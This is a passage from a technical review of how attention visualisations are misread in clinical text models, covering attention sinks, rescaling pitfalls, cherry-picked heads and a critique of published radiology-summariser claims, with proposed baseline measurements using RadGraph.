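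Softmax encourages sinks because the weights must sum to 1 even when a head has no useful information to add. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that sinks are necessary for an artificial task, in which the model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. To output zero, the model has to put its weight on a token whose value vector is zero. Ordinary tokens are unsuitable because their value vectors must carry content in case a trigger follows, but the start marker has no content to carry. Ran-Milo proved that a single-layer softmax model can come close to perfect on this task only by putting nearly all its weight on the start marker at every position except the trigger. A deeper model must do so in at least one layer and position. ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to 1, can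 solve the task without a sink.

The proof covers self-attention, but cross-attention has the same constraint, and the shrunken value vectors in the translation models fit the explanation well. That explanation is probably incomplete. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's sink to a specific set of components, each of which is missing from some other model that still has sinks. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) warns that sinks that look the same can come from different computations. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes evidence that some sinks add nearly the same vector whatever the text. Such a sink affects the output but carries no information about the particular patient.

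A picture alone can't establish that a token is a sink, because it shows the token's weight and not its contribution. Through context mixing, the vector at a full stop may hold information about the whole sentence, so a strong line to the full stop could be a real use of the source. Checking the length of the value vectors helps to separate the two cases. Numerical rules can also miss sinks in short reports. One rule in the survey by Su and colleagues flags any token whose total weight exceeds a multiple of the average, and one study set the multiple at 1,000. In a report of 250 tokens, even a token that took all the weight would reach only 250 times the average, so the rule would never find a sink at that setting.

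### Dropping a token and rescaling

Many analysts remove markers and punctuation so that the weights on medical words become visible. Mutisya and Mugane set the weights of the unwanted tokens to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1, as with the source columns of T5Gemma 2. BertViz has no such filter, so analysts have to do this before passing it the weights.

Suppose that, when the model predicts "pneumonia", head A puts 0.70 of its attention on the separator at the end of the source, 0.15 on "consolidation", 0.05 on "effusion" and 0.10 elsewhere. Dropping the separator leaves 0.30, so rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 raises "consolidation" to 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50. Head B puts much more on the separator than head A does.

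| Source token | Head A, raw | Head A, rescaled | Head B, raw | Head B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.70 | – | 0.97 | – |
| consolidation | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.015 | 0.50 |
| effusion | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| elsewhere | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.010 | 0.33 |

After rescaling, the two heads look identical, although head A gave ten times as much weight to the words of the report. The weight on "consolidation" is three times the weight on "effusion" both before and after rescaling, so the rescaled weights are safe for comparing words within a row but not for comparing heads.

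The leftover weights show that the model attends to the right source words to some extent, despite the sink. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà set the weights on the closing tokens to zero, the alignment error rate fell from 47.7 to 39.3 for the word being predicted and from 29.8 to 23.5 for the input word. But filtering can also reverse the general impression of a model. Mutisya and Mugane's measure of how evenly attention is spread, where 100 per cent is perfectly even, rose from 36.7 to 70.7 per cent after filtering. They recommend reporting raw and filtered results side by side.

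When heads are pooled after removing the separator, the result depends on whether the remaining weights are rescaled before or after averaging. Suppose one head puts 0.10 on the separator and 0.09 on "consolidation", and another puts 0.98 and 0.018. Rescaling each head first gives 0.10 and 0.90 for "consolidation", with an average of 0.50. Averaging first and then rescaling gives 0.12. Rescaling first counts both heads equally, even though the second put only 0.02 of its attention on tokens other than the separator. Mutisya and Mugane rescale first, so their filtered averages also give such heads equal weight.

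Choosing which tokens to drop also takes some medical judgement. For radiology reports, the list should not include the question mark, which can express a doubtful diagnosis, or "no", which is short and common but reverses the meaning of a finding.

### Choosing heads and examples

The model view makes it easy to find a head whose attention looks medically sensible. If a pattern appears by chance in 5 per cent of heads, it will appear in about seven heads of a 144-head model (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). If the heads were independent, the probability of finding none would be $0.95^{144}$, or about 0.0006. An analyst who browses until such a head turns up is therefore almost certain to find one by chance. Browsing 20 reports instead of one raises the expected number of chance matches to 144 (20 × 7.2).

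Five per cent is a reasonable assumption. The invented report has 13 words, excluding full stops, so if each head gave its largest weight to a random word, about 11 of the 144 heads would land on "consolidation". Real heads don't assign weight at random, and a proper baseline requires counts over many reports, but the figure gives a sense of how little one matching head means.

A good caption gives the reader the numbers needed to judge this. For the invented report, it might read:

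> The figure shows cross-attention weights from layer 6, head 4, as the model predicts "pneumonia". The raw weights were 0.70 on the separator and 0.15 on "consolidation". The figure omits the separator and rescales the rest of the row. Of the 144 heads, 9 gave "consolidation" the highest weight of any word. The report was drawn at random from 200 whose summaries contain "pneumonia".

The count keeps readers from mistaking the picture for evidence, because it shows that nine heads are no more than random picking would produce. If the analyst chose the report for its clarity, the caption should give that reason and the number of reports examined. In the methods section, the analyst should name the exact model version and state whether the pattern was defined before or after looking. It also helps to print a few randomly drawn heads and reports next to the chosen ones, and HTML export makes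 it easy to supply the full model view to readers who have permission to see the data.

Exploring on one set of material and testing on another is a stronger safeguard. *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, for example, looked for cross-attention patterns in the smallest versions of T5 and BART, and kept the larger versions and two further datasets for the evaluation.

### Other ways to display the weights

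A plain heatmap shows the table of weights with output tokens as rows, source tokens as columns and darker cells for larger weights. It prints better than a web of lines, and a sink stands out as a vertical stripe. The main risk is misreading the colour scale, because plotting software often stretches it to fit the data. A cell of 0.05 can then be the darkest in one picture and nearly white in another, so heatmaps that readers will compare need the same fixed scale.

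The Inseq toolkit also draws tables of source against output tokens, but it can fill them with attribution scores, which estimate how strongly each source token affected the prediction. This makes it a better starting point for questions about influence. BertViz's documentation also refers users with such questions to other tools.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models*, built an interface that addresses some of the problems of choosing heads and examples. Every document in the collection appears as a point on a scatter plot, which the user can colour or filter by length or summary quality. A second panel shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to each head's weights, averaged over the collection, with separate cells for cross-attention and decoder self-attention. The user can then open the heads that most affect the predictions, instead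 of those that look most medical. In a translation model with six layers of eight heads, only a few heads were important.

The interface also suits long reports better than BertViz does, because it prints the source as running text and fits 250 tokens into a paragraph. When the user clicks on an output word, it shades each source word by its weight. However, a head that matters only when the model writes "pneumonia" could score low on average in a collection where most chests are normal, so an analyst interested in one diagnosis should recompute the scores on reports that contain it.

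## What published attention pictures are said to show about medical knowledge

De Padua and Qureshi claimed that a summariser had learned radiology facts, and they based this on a BertViz picture of its cross-attention weights. They presented the work in 2022 as a project for a Stanford course on language processing, titled *Summarizing Radiology Reports' Findings into Impressions*, and published it as a journal article in 2024. Other groups have drawn similar conclusions from pictures of models that read diagnosis codes, clinical notes or X-rays. Most of these pictures are plausible explanations, meaning they look right to a human expert, but a model that had only learned which terms tend to occur together could also produce them.

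### The model and its score

De Padua and Qureshi sampled about 97,000 MIMIC-CXR reports that had both Findings and an Impression. Their first models wrote the Impression from the Findings alone. They later added the sections giving the reason for the examination, the technique and any earlier images, and shuffled the section order between rounds of training to vary the data. Their BERT2BERT model scored 58.75 on ROUGE-L, 1.38 points above the best earlier model they compared it with.

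The formula for ROUGE-L is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = 100 \times \frac{2L}{c + r}$$

Here $c$ is the number of words in the model's summary and $r$ is the number in the radiologist's. $L$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both summaries, possibly with other words in between.

In an example from the article, the radiologist wrote "No evidence of pneumonia" and the model wrote "Mild cardiomegaly. No evidence of pneumonia". The two share four words in order, so the ROUGE-L score is 100 × 8/10 = 80. The model lost 20 points for mentioning an enlarged heart, although the Findings report one. "Evidence of pneumonia" reverses the diagnosis but would have scored 86, because it has no extra words. A high ROUGE-L score mainly shows that a model has learned how radiologists phrase their Impressions.

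Medical pretraining did not raise the score either. A model built from Clinical-Longformer, which was pretrained on a large body of clinical text, scored 41.7, far below BERT2BERT, which was built from general-purpose BERT. The comparison is rough because the clinical model trained for four rounds and BERT2BERT for six, but it gives no evidence that doing well on this task takes much medical knowledge.

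### The picture behind the claims

According to de Padua and Qureshi, the model "has learned a few radiology facts". They list three:

- "Pneumonia corresponds to pleural surfaces."
- Normal physiology implies the absence of disease, so that "No pneumonia" equals "Normal heart and lungs".
- "Chest" refers to both the heart and the lungs.

The evidence for all three is a single figure in the appendix. Its caption gives only the type of model, the type of weights and the name of the drawing tool. The article doesn't explain which report, layer or head the authors chose, or how many they looked at before choosing. It includes no count of how often the patterns occur and no control, such as the weights for an unrelated word or for a model with untrained cross-attention. These omissions matter more than how the figure looks, because browsing is very likely to turn up a head that looks sensible.

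The article also doesn't make clear whether the authors allowed for the one-position shift. If they didn't, they may have read the wrong row for "pneumonia".

A medical resident read some of the summaries and found that they captured the source well. This is modest evidence that the summaries are good, but the resident doesn't seem to have assessed the attention weights.

The authors used more careful and fairer wording elsewhere. They introduced the three facts as observations that "hint at some of the operating mechanisms" of the model, and called for simple baseline measurements followed by a thorough investigation of its knowledge. The 2022 abstract lists an analysis of the model's "radiology knowledge gain" among the contributions, while the 2024 abstract mentions only its performance. The body of the article keeps the original claim but adds no new evidence.

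### Pneumonia and the pleura

Pneumonia is an infection of the lung tissue, not of the pleura, the thin double membrane around each lung. It often causes fluid to collect between the membrane's layers, but doctors treat this fluid, called pleural effusion, as a separate diagnosis. In *A Transformer-based representation-learning model with unified processing of multimodal input*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2023) took diagnoses from the discharge summaries of a large Chinese hospital, with 21,409 cases of pneumonia and 4,713 of pleural effusion in separate categories.

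So the first "fact" is false as a statement about where pneumonia occurs. It is true if "corresponds to" means only that the two conditions often occur together, but then the model has learned a co-occurrence and not which part of the body the disease affects.

The words also occur together in reports on patients who have neither condition, because radiologists list what they have ruled out. De Padua and Qureshi print an example source that contains "No pleural effusions. No pneumonia." A MIMIC-CXR report in *RIHA* (2026), a paper on generating reports from X-rays, lists consolidation, pleural effusion and pneumothorax as absent in a single sentence. "Pleural surfaces" also sounds like a phrase from such lists, where radiologists typically use it to record that the surfaces look normal.

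A decoder that is about to write "pneumonia" could therefore attend to "pleural" for several reasons. Context mixing may have carried information from "No pneumonia" into the vectors of neighbouring words, in which case the decoder would be copying "pneumonia" even though the line points to "pleural". The decoder could also be following the usual order of a list, or it could have learned that effusions accompany pneumonia. BertViz would draw the same line in all three cases. A researcher would need reports in which one condition is present without the other to separate these explanations, such as pneumonia with a normal pleura or an effusion caused by heart failure.

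### Normal anatomy and the absence of disease

The second claim is medically sound in only one direction. Lungs that look normal on an X-ray show no pneumonia, but a patient without pneumonia can have other problems. The patient in the article's sample summary had no evidence of pneumonia but did have an enlarged heart and several healed rib fractures. Attention weights can't show this difference because they can't indicate that one statement follows from another.

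A simpler explanation for the pattern is that normal reports use stock wording. De Padua and Qureshi gave every normal report the same summary, "There is no cardiopulmonary process", and it scored 53.2. Their model scored 77.6 on these reports. (They measured the model with a variant called ROUGE-LSUM, which gives the same result when each summary is a single line.) The fixed summary, which uses nothing from the source report, thus scored more than two-thirds as high as the model.

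Better wording would probably raise the fixed sentence's score further. Radiologists often write "No acute cardiopulmonary process" for a normal chest. Against that Impression, the fixed sentence scores 67, while the radiologists' phrase would score 100.

The model's remaining lead of 24 points doesn't have to come from medical reasoning either. Much of it could come from choosing the right stock sentence. For instance, if the referring doctor asked about pneumonia, the Impression is more likely to read "No evidence of pneumonia" than "No acute cardiopulmonary process", and the model has access to the question because the source includes the reason for the examination. De Padua and Qureshi similarly suggest that the model may have learned to detect normal reports and respond with a few standard phrases.

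A model that worked this way would be expected to attend to "normal", "heart" and "lungs" while writing "No evidence of pneumonia", because those words help it recognise a normal report. The resulting picture would look the same as the one the authors interpret as medical inference. The model's scores on reports of disease are about half as high as on normal reports, which also fits this explanation, although the authors point out that diseases allow a wider range of Impressions.

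### The word "chest"

The third claim is anatomically correct, but it is also the one a picture could most easily appear to confirm. Nearly every chest X-ray report discusses both the heart and the lungs, so any output word that spreads its attention over the Findings will put some weight on both. The authors could have checked whether the pattern was specific to "chest" by looking at a neutral word in the same summary, such as "evidence". If that word also attended to the heart and lungs, the pattern would have little to do with the meaning of "chest".

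Even a pattern specific to "chest" might not come from the radiology reports. The chest is often mentioned with the heart and lungs in ordinary English, so BERT could have learned this association in pretraining. Comparing the encoder's vectors before and after fine-tuning would be a better way to look for what the reports added.

### Whether the source contained the Impression

The figure is also hard to interpret because the Impression may have been part of the source, in which case the model could have copied it.

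The article is inconsistent about whether the model's inputs include the Impression. The conclusion lists it as an input, and the source in the printed example includes an Impression ending "No evidence pneumonia", where the model must produce "No evidence of pneumonia." But the description of the data names only the Findings and three background sections as inputs, and the account of how the authors filtered the reports treats the Impression as separate from the "input fields".

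The score of 58.75 suggests that not every source contained the answer. If every source had included the exact Impression, the model should have learned to copy it and scored close to 100. This argument is weaker if the Impression in the source often differed from the required output, as it does in the example. Copying that 17-word Impression in full would score only 29 against the four-word target, although a model could learn to copy just the last sentence, which would score 86.

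A leak across the whole data set therefore seems unlikely but possible. If it did happen, the model's scores overstate its ability, and the strongest cross-attention lines may run from each output word to its own copy in the source. Anyone with the original code could find out by printing the source tokens.

Even without a leak, the model can often copy the output word from the source. In the printed example, "pneumonia" also occurs in the Findings and in the reason for the examination, where the referring doctor asks the radiologist to rule it out. A picture meant to show medical inference should come from a report whose source doesn't contain the output word.

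### Four other clinical studies

Similar claims appear in research on other clinical tasks. *Med-BERT* (Rasmy, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) pretrains an encoder on diagnosis codes from a database of 28 million patients, then uses it to predict disease. *Graph-Text Multi-Modal Pre-training for Medical Representation Learning* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2022) presents MedGTX, which uses cross-attention to connect a patient's coded hospital record with the discharge summary. *BERT-XML* (Zhang, Liu and Razavian, 2020) trains a model to assign diagnosis codes to clinical notes. Zhou and colleagues' model, IRENE, diagnoses lung disease from an X-ray, the patient's complaint, laboratory results, age and sex.

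| Study | What the pictures showed | How many examples | Who judged | What control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmy and colleagues | Links between related diagnosis codes, such as diabetes and insulin use | Three figures, with more in the supplement | Clinical experts, method not described | None for attention; a model without pretraining for accuracy |
| Park and colleagues | Links between codes and matching or related terms in the text | Six | The authors | None |
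| Zhang, Liu and Razavian | Words highlighted for a hip fracture code; heads with short and long range | Two notes | The authors | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | Links between words in the complaint and regions of the X-ray | One patient | The authors | A version without cross-attention, compared on total token scores |

MedGTX provides the most convincing examples. In one, the abbreviation "uti" in the discharge summary attends to the code for urinary tract infection. In another, the code for acute kidney failure attends to "acute renal failure". The model receives each code as an arbitrary symbol without its wording, so it had to learn these matches. They are easy to check, because a researcher could look up synonyms in a medical dictionary and count how often the largest weight falls on a synonym.

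Other MedGTX examples are harder to assess. The code for a body mass index of 32 attends to high blood fats, diabetes and osteoarthritis, a pattern Park and colleagues describe as clinically meaningful. Obesity raises the risk of all three, but they are also common among hospital patients. It's hard to tell whether the pattern has anything to do with obesity without knowing how much attention weight an unrelated code, such as one for a broken wrist, gives the same conditions.

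Park and colleagues also trained a version of MedGTX with no cross-attention. It ranked the discharge summary that belonged to a record in its top ten 51.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.1 per cent for the full model. But it was about as good at detecting wrong codes that the researchers had substituted for the original ones, scoring 84.1 on diagnoses and procedures against the full model's 84.3. MedGTX's cross-attention may therefore show sensible links without being necessary for every task that seems to depend on them.

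In Med-BERT's main example, a code for type 2 diabetes attends to a code for long-term insulin use. The connection makes medical sense, but it also follows from American coding rules, which call for the insulin code alongside the diabetes code when a patient takes insulin. Med-BERT's main pretraining task was to predict a hidden code from the others in the record, which directly rewards learning such pairs.

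The choice of layers is another weakness. Rasmy and colleagues found medically meaningful patterns in the middle two of six layers and described the last two as "difficult to interpret". In their 2020 preprint, they singled out the third layer as the most interpretable for a sample patient. Their pictures of the fine-tuned models come from the second layer for heart failure and the fourth for pancreatic cancer. Different layers may well do different things, but choosing a layer after seeing the patterns raises the same problem as browsing for heads.

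To measure the value of pretraining, they fine-tuned a copy of the model from random parameters. Its accuracy in predicting pancreatic cancer was 75.2, compared with 81.7 for the pretrained model, on a scale where guessing scores 50. This copy would have been a suitable control, because drawing both models' attention weights for the same patients would have shown which links came from pretraining.

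*al-BERT*, a 2024 article on predicting disease from medical records, has the same problem on a smaller scale. It uses BertViz to display 15 of the 75 codes in one patient's sequence, and cites a strong link between hypertension and diabetes in layer 3 as support for a prediction of diabetes. The two conditions are common and often occur together, so co-occurrence alone would produce such a link.

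### When the medical interpretation fits too easily

The hip example in *BERT-XML* shows how an attention picture can look plausible without supporting the diagnosis. The model assigned attention weights to the words of a physiotherapy note for the code "right hip fracture". According to Zhang, Liu and Razavian, it successfully identified key terms such as "right hip pain" and "s/p labral", which refers to an earlier repair of the cartilage rim of the hip socket. These terms concern the correct joint, but they would fit almost any diagnosis of the right hip. There is no mention of a fracture anywhere in the printed extract, and a torn rim is a different injury.

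The model's design may also have produced part of this pattern. The model calculates the weights by comparing each diagnosis code's vector with every word in the note. Zhang, Liu and Razavian initialised these vectors by running each code's official description through BERT, because the model took a long time to start learning when the vectors were random. A code with "right hip" in its description could therefore have given those words more weight before the model was trained on any coded notes.

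Zhou and colleagues are unusually direct about the limits of cross-attention. Words such as "sputum", "dyspnea" (shortness of breath) and "years" may have no visible counterpart in an X-ray, so they call it "infeasible" to use cross-attention maps to find the regions that correspond to them. They nevertheless suggest that the maps offer some clinical insight, and interpret each one for a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways:

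- "Sputum" attends to the windpipe and the lower lungs. The authors consider this reasonable because sputum often occurs in the windpipe and the lower lungs show signs of COPD.
- "Dyspnea" attends to most of the lungs, which they explain by noting that problems anywhere in the lungs can cause breathlessness.
- "Years" attends to the area around the airways, which they connect with chronic bronchitis.

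Narrow and broad patterns both count as medically sensible here. The authors also found that attention was nearly uniform over 90 of the laboratory tests, and suggested that these tests help rule out other diseases. *Arbitrary Data as Images* (2025) takes a similar step with a model that read the measurements, drugs, heart tracing and notes of a patient who died in hospital. The model's attention to the heart tracing was diffuse, which the paper interpreted as a focus on how all the leads interact. If concentrated, broad and uniform attention can all support the same conclusion, the picture doesn't test it. The analyst needs to state in advance which pattern would count against the claim.

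Comparing IRENE with a version that lacked cross-attention doesn't solve this. Zhou and colleagues summed the scores of the top 25 per cent of tokens, found a higher total with cross-attention, and concluded that cross-attention improved the identification of important tokens. But the scores themselves seem to determine which tokens count as important, so a higher total doesn't necessarily mean that the model picked better ones.

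Their experiments on removing inputs are more informative. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the model scored 0.924 with all its inputs, 0.860 without the patient's complaint and 0.543 without the X-ray. This agrees with the attention weights for the COPD patient, where the X-ray received nearly 80 per cent and the complaint about 16. The removal results come from a test set of 3,558 patients and measure how much the model's performance depends on each input, so they are useful even without an attention picture. They support claims about which kinds of input matter, but not about individual words or regions.

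### Pictures from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use attention pictures in much the same way. *CogRad* (2026) presents a system of several cooperating models that writes radiology reports, and shows heatmaps for a few representative X-rays. The maps are meant to provide "a transparent link between radiographic evidence and the generated narrative". In one example, attention centres on the heart and lower lungs, and the report describes a normal heart and no acute abnormality. Attention to the same area would have been just as reasonable if the heart had been enlarged, so the map doesn't help a reader decide whether the report is right.

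*RIHA* offers slightly stronger evidence than a single picture by showing its attention maps next to those of a simpler baseline model. For keywords such as "pleural effusion", its attention covers a more precise area than the baseline's, and the paper presents this as validation that the model has learned where findings occur. But a small, neat area isn't necessarily accurate, and comparing the maps with outlines drawn by radiologists on many X-rays would be a more direct test.

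*The Joint Entity-Relation Extraction Model Based on Span and Interactive Fusion Representation* (2025) uses cross-attention to extract relations from Chinese medical texts, including instructions on which drugs not to combine. In the drug example, the highest weight falls on a phrase that means roughly "must not be used with". This supports the modest, plausible claim that the model uses a sentence's wording to detect the relation, but it doesn't suggest that the model has learned why the drugs are incompatible. The evidence is only one example from each of two data sets, but it would be easy to count how often such phrases receive the highest weight.

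Some newer systems do more than display the raw weights. HistoGPT writes reports on skin biopsies from very large microscope images. Its language model attends to 640 vectors that summarise the image, so a high cross-attention weight can't by itself identify a region. *Generating dermatopathology reports from gigapixel whole slide images with HistoGPT* describes calculating how sensitive each vector is to each patch of the image, then combining these values using the cross-attention weights of the word of interest. Text summarisers also need a way to trace vectors back to the input, because their encoders mix context into each word's vector.

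Naznin and colleagues use attention to select part of the model's input. Their system identifies the most important patches of the chest X-rays, estimates how much the front and side views each contribute, and passes only the selected patches to T5 along with the text. A poor choice of patches should lead to measurably worse Impressions. Good results would show that the selection is useful, but they wouldn't show what the model has learned about the anatomy in those patches.

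Few of these studies asked outside experts whether the pictures helped them. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) did, in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, using a model that sorts medical articles by study type, such as randomised trial or systematic review. Five medical experts each classified 200 articles. They saw the model's prediction and its probability and, in most conditions, the abstract with words highlighted according to their attention weights.

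The experts rated the highlighted words low, at about 1.6 to 2.6 out of 5 on average in the main comparisons, but rated the model's probability above 4. Inaccurate predictions are unlikely to explain the difference, because the model classified articles very well. The highlights came from the last layer, averaged over its heads, so a better choice of heads might have helped. The study was also small, and recognising a type of study is easier than judging a diagnosis.

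The way Carvallo and colleagues drew the weights also affected the ratings. The experts preferred shaded backgrounds to bars under the words, although bars show the size of a weight more precisely. They reported the least frustration with plain text (27.8 out of 100), followed by shading (30.3) and bars (49.4).

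## Measuring whether a pattern holds across many reports

To test a general claim such as "the summariser links pneumonia to the pleura", an analyst defines the pattern in advance, measures how much of the model's attention fits it in each of many reports, and compares the average with what word frequency, word position or chance would produce. Much of this method comes from research on news articles.

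### Two studies of news summaries

*Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) starts with visualisations of attention in a transformer that summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles. The model had 32 cross-attention heads, eight in each of its four decoder layers. Some heads seemed to pick out places, people or organisations, but the pattern did not hold in other articles. For example, one head that seemed to follow names did not do so in a story about a butter cookie craze in Hong Kong.

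To see how general the patterns were, the researchers ran 1,000 articles through the model and used software to tag named entities, such as people, places and organisations. These made up about 10 per cent of the words. The most specialised cross-attention head gave them 27 per cent of its attention on average, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points between articles. The group's follow-up, *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019), gives the average as 30 per cent. That is well above the entities' share of the words, but about 70 per cent of the head's attention still goes to other words.

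The researchers identified this head as the "location head" they had seen in the pictures. In their table, however, organisations received the largest share of its attention to names, at 47 per cent. None of the 32 heads gave places the largest share. The head may still attend to places more than their frequency would suggest, but testing this would require a separate count.

A count can also miss a real pattern if the categories are wrong. One attention head usually attended to names, but the same attention head attended to the lions in a story about a lion that got its head stuck in a barrel. The lions are the main characters but aren't named entities, so the attention head scored low.

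The location head also depended on the training run. A second model with the same design and data, but a different random start, also had heads that favoured names, but no location head. It had two heads that concentrated on verbs, which the first model lacked. Its average ROUGE-1 score, which counts shared single words, was almost the same as the first model's (38.81 against 38.76), but the two models' ROUGE scores on individual articles differed by eight points on average.

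In the follow-up, Baan and colleagues switched off one head at a time and compared the scores of 1,000 summaries. Only removing the copy head, which the model had learned to use for copying words directly from the article, significantly changed ROUGE-1. They then trained the model with a penalty on every active head, to shut down those it didn't need. This shut down 34 of 64 heads (20 in the encoder's self-attention and 14 in the cross-attention), and ROUGE-1 fell only from 38.76 to 38.67. The heads shut down included the location head but none of those that attended to neighbouring words.

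This doesn't prove that the location head did nothing in the original model, because other heads may have taken over its function. A summary with a reversed diagnosis can still get a high ROUGE score, so an analyst who removes heads from a clinical model should also check the diagnoses.

Baan and colleagues also tried replacing softmax with sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero. The heads then looked more specialised, and removing any one of nine heads significantly changed the score. But the model could now lose even more heads, 43 of 64, with little effect on ROUGE. So the model didn't need more of its heads, even though they looked more specialised.

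### Heads move when a model is retrained

More recent work covers more training runs, though in small decoder-only models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) looked for heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of open models trained from several random seeds. These heads appeared at a consistent time in training, but their position varied. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

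Other researchers have repeated their measurements in this way. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of attention heads that may help a model interpret ambiguous words, repeated its measurements on nine versions of the same small model at 154 points in training. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares heads' attention scores across random starts, and criticises research that analyses single heads without showing that those heads are representative.

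"Layer 6, head 4" therefore has no fixed meaning across training runs. After retraining a summariser, the analyst has to search all the heads again using the same rule. Baan and colleagues measured every head in their second model, so the location head hadn't just moved to a different position.

### Reference pairs from RadGraph

Applying the method to chest reports requires a list of which findings go with which parts of the body, and the list must not come from the attention weights. *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) is a good starting point. It is a collection of radiology reports in which radiologists or software have marked the medical terms and the relations between them.

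The scheme has two main kinds of term. An Anatomy term is a part of the body, such as "lung". An Observation is a finding or diagnosis, such as "effusion", and carries one of three labels: definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. Three relations connect the terms:

- *Located At* links an observation to a part of the body.
- *Modify* links a describing word to the term it describes.
- *Suggestive Of* links one observation to another that the radiologist infers from it.

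In the invented report, "Consolidation in the right lower lobe" would give a Located At relation from "consolidation" to "lobe", with "right" and "lower" modifying "lobe". "No pleural effusion" would also give one, from "effusion" to "pleural", but with "effusion" marked as definitely absent.

Radiologists annotated 500 MIMIC-CXR reports by hand, marking 3,733 Located At relations. Jain and colleagues trained a model on these annotations and used it to label 220,763 MIMIC-CXR reports, which produced about 1.55 million more Located At relations, or seven per report. The model's F1 score for Located At on MIMIC-CXR was 0.861, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of extracted relations that are correct with the share of correct relations that the model finds. Two radiologists compared with each other scored 0.949. The automatic labels are good enough for averages over thousands of reports,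 but an analyst should check the most important pairs by hand.

Some relation names are misleading. In *RadGraph2* (2023), a later version of the scheme, Located At can connect "enlarged" to "silhouette" in the phrase "cardiac silhouette is not enlarged", though this describes a property of the heart's outline rather than a disease at a location. Radiologists can also disagree about what counts as anatomy. In the phrase "pleural tube", one annotator marked "pleural" as a part of the body and another as a type of tube. Jain and colleagues considered the second reading correct, since a misplaced pleural tube may not be in the pleura.

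A Located At relation also describes only one patient. It can show where this patient's consolidation is, but the source in the invented example never mentions pneumonia, so it has no such relation for that word. The analyst therefore also needs a general list. One way to make it is to count which anatomy terms radiologists link to "pneumonia" across many other reports, then ask a radiologist to remove any pairs that are frequent but medically wrong or misleading.

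Analysing present and absent findings separately helps, because attention to "pleural" in "No pleural effusion" may have little to do with where a disease occurs. About 23 per cent of the observations in the automatically labelled MIMIC-CXR reports are definitely absent. RadGraph covers only the Findings and Impression sections. If the summariser also reads the reason for the examination, the analyst has to label that section separately or exclude its words from the count.

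### Measuring the share and finding a fair comparison

Suppose the model writes "pneumonia" in $R$ reports. For report $r$, let $S_r$ be the source tokens that name the chosen anatomy, $n_r$ the total number of source tokens, and $A_{rj}$ the weight on source token $j$ when the model predicts "pneumonia". The average attention share $a$ and the average share of the text $b$ are

$$a = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{j \in S_r} A_{rj} \qquad b = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{|S_r|}{n_r}$$

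The ratio $a/b$ shows how much more attention the anatomy receives than it would if the head spread its weight evenly.

An analyst could use this to test de Padua and Qureshi's claim that "pneumonia corresponds to pleural surfaces". For example, if pleural words make up 0.04 of the source but receive 0.12 of one head's attention when the model generates "pneumonia", the ratio is 3, which seems like good evidence for the claim.

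But suppose that the head gives pleural words 0.11 of its attention, on average, when the model writes any other word. The ratio specific to pneumonia is then 0.12 / 0.11 = 1.09. The head attends to pleural words almost as much when the model writes "no", "acute" or "heart", so most of the threefold preference is not specific to pneumonia.

Position could explain a preference like this. If pleural words make up 0.04 of a 250-token source, they account for 10 tokens. Suppose all 10 are in the last 50 tokens of the report, and the head always spreads 0.55 of its attention evenly over those 50. Pleural words would then receive 0.55 × 10/50 = 0.11 even if the head did not respond to their meaning. To estimate this baseline from real data, the analyst can average the head's attention at each relative position over many reports and output words, and add up the averages for the positions where the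 pleural words occur.

Another useful comparison is a model with untrained cross-attention. For BERT2BERT, this means keeping the pretrained encoder and decoder but leaving the cross-attention weights random. T5's cross-attention is already pretrained, so the better comparison is T5 before fine-tuning on radiology reports, which shows what the fine-tuning added. The table gives invented results for all four comparisons.

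| Comparison | Share on pleural words | Ratio for "pneumonia" (0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over the source | 0.04 | 3.00 |
| Untrained cross-attention | 0.05 | 2.40 |
| Usual attention at the same positions | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| All other output words | 0.11 | 1.09 |

The ratio of 2.40 would show that training made the head attend more to pleural words, or at least to the places where they occur, but not that the head had learned anything about pneumonia.

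Comparing "pneumonia" with all other output words is still a fairly lenient test, because many of those words are short and common, like "no", and diagnoses in general may attend to anatomy more than such words do. The analyst should also compare "pneumonia" with other diagnoses, and pleural words with other anatomy, such as "lung", "heart" and "rib". If the head has learned where diseases occur, "effusion" should attend more to pleural words and "pneumonia" more to lung words. Reports in which the output word already occurs in the source belong in a separate group, since the model may be copying it.

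Attention sinks can change or even reverse the result. For example, separators and full stops might receive 0.60 of the attention when the model writes "pneumonia" and 0.70 when it writes other words. After the analyst drops them and rescales, the share for pleural words rises from 0.12 to 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30 for "pneumonia" and from 0.11 to 0.11 / 0.30 = 0.37 for the other words. The specific ratio falls from 1.09 to 0.82, so the head now seems to attend less to pleural words when the model writes "pneumonia" than when it writes other words. Both ratios are valid, but the first compares shares of all the head's attention and the second compares shares of its attention to words. A paper should report both.

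### Uncertainty, held-out reports and training runs

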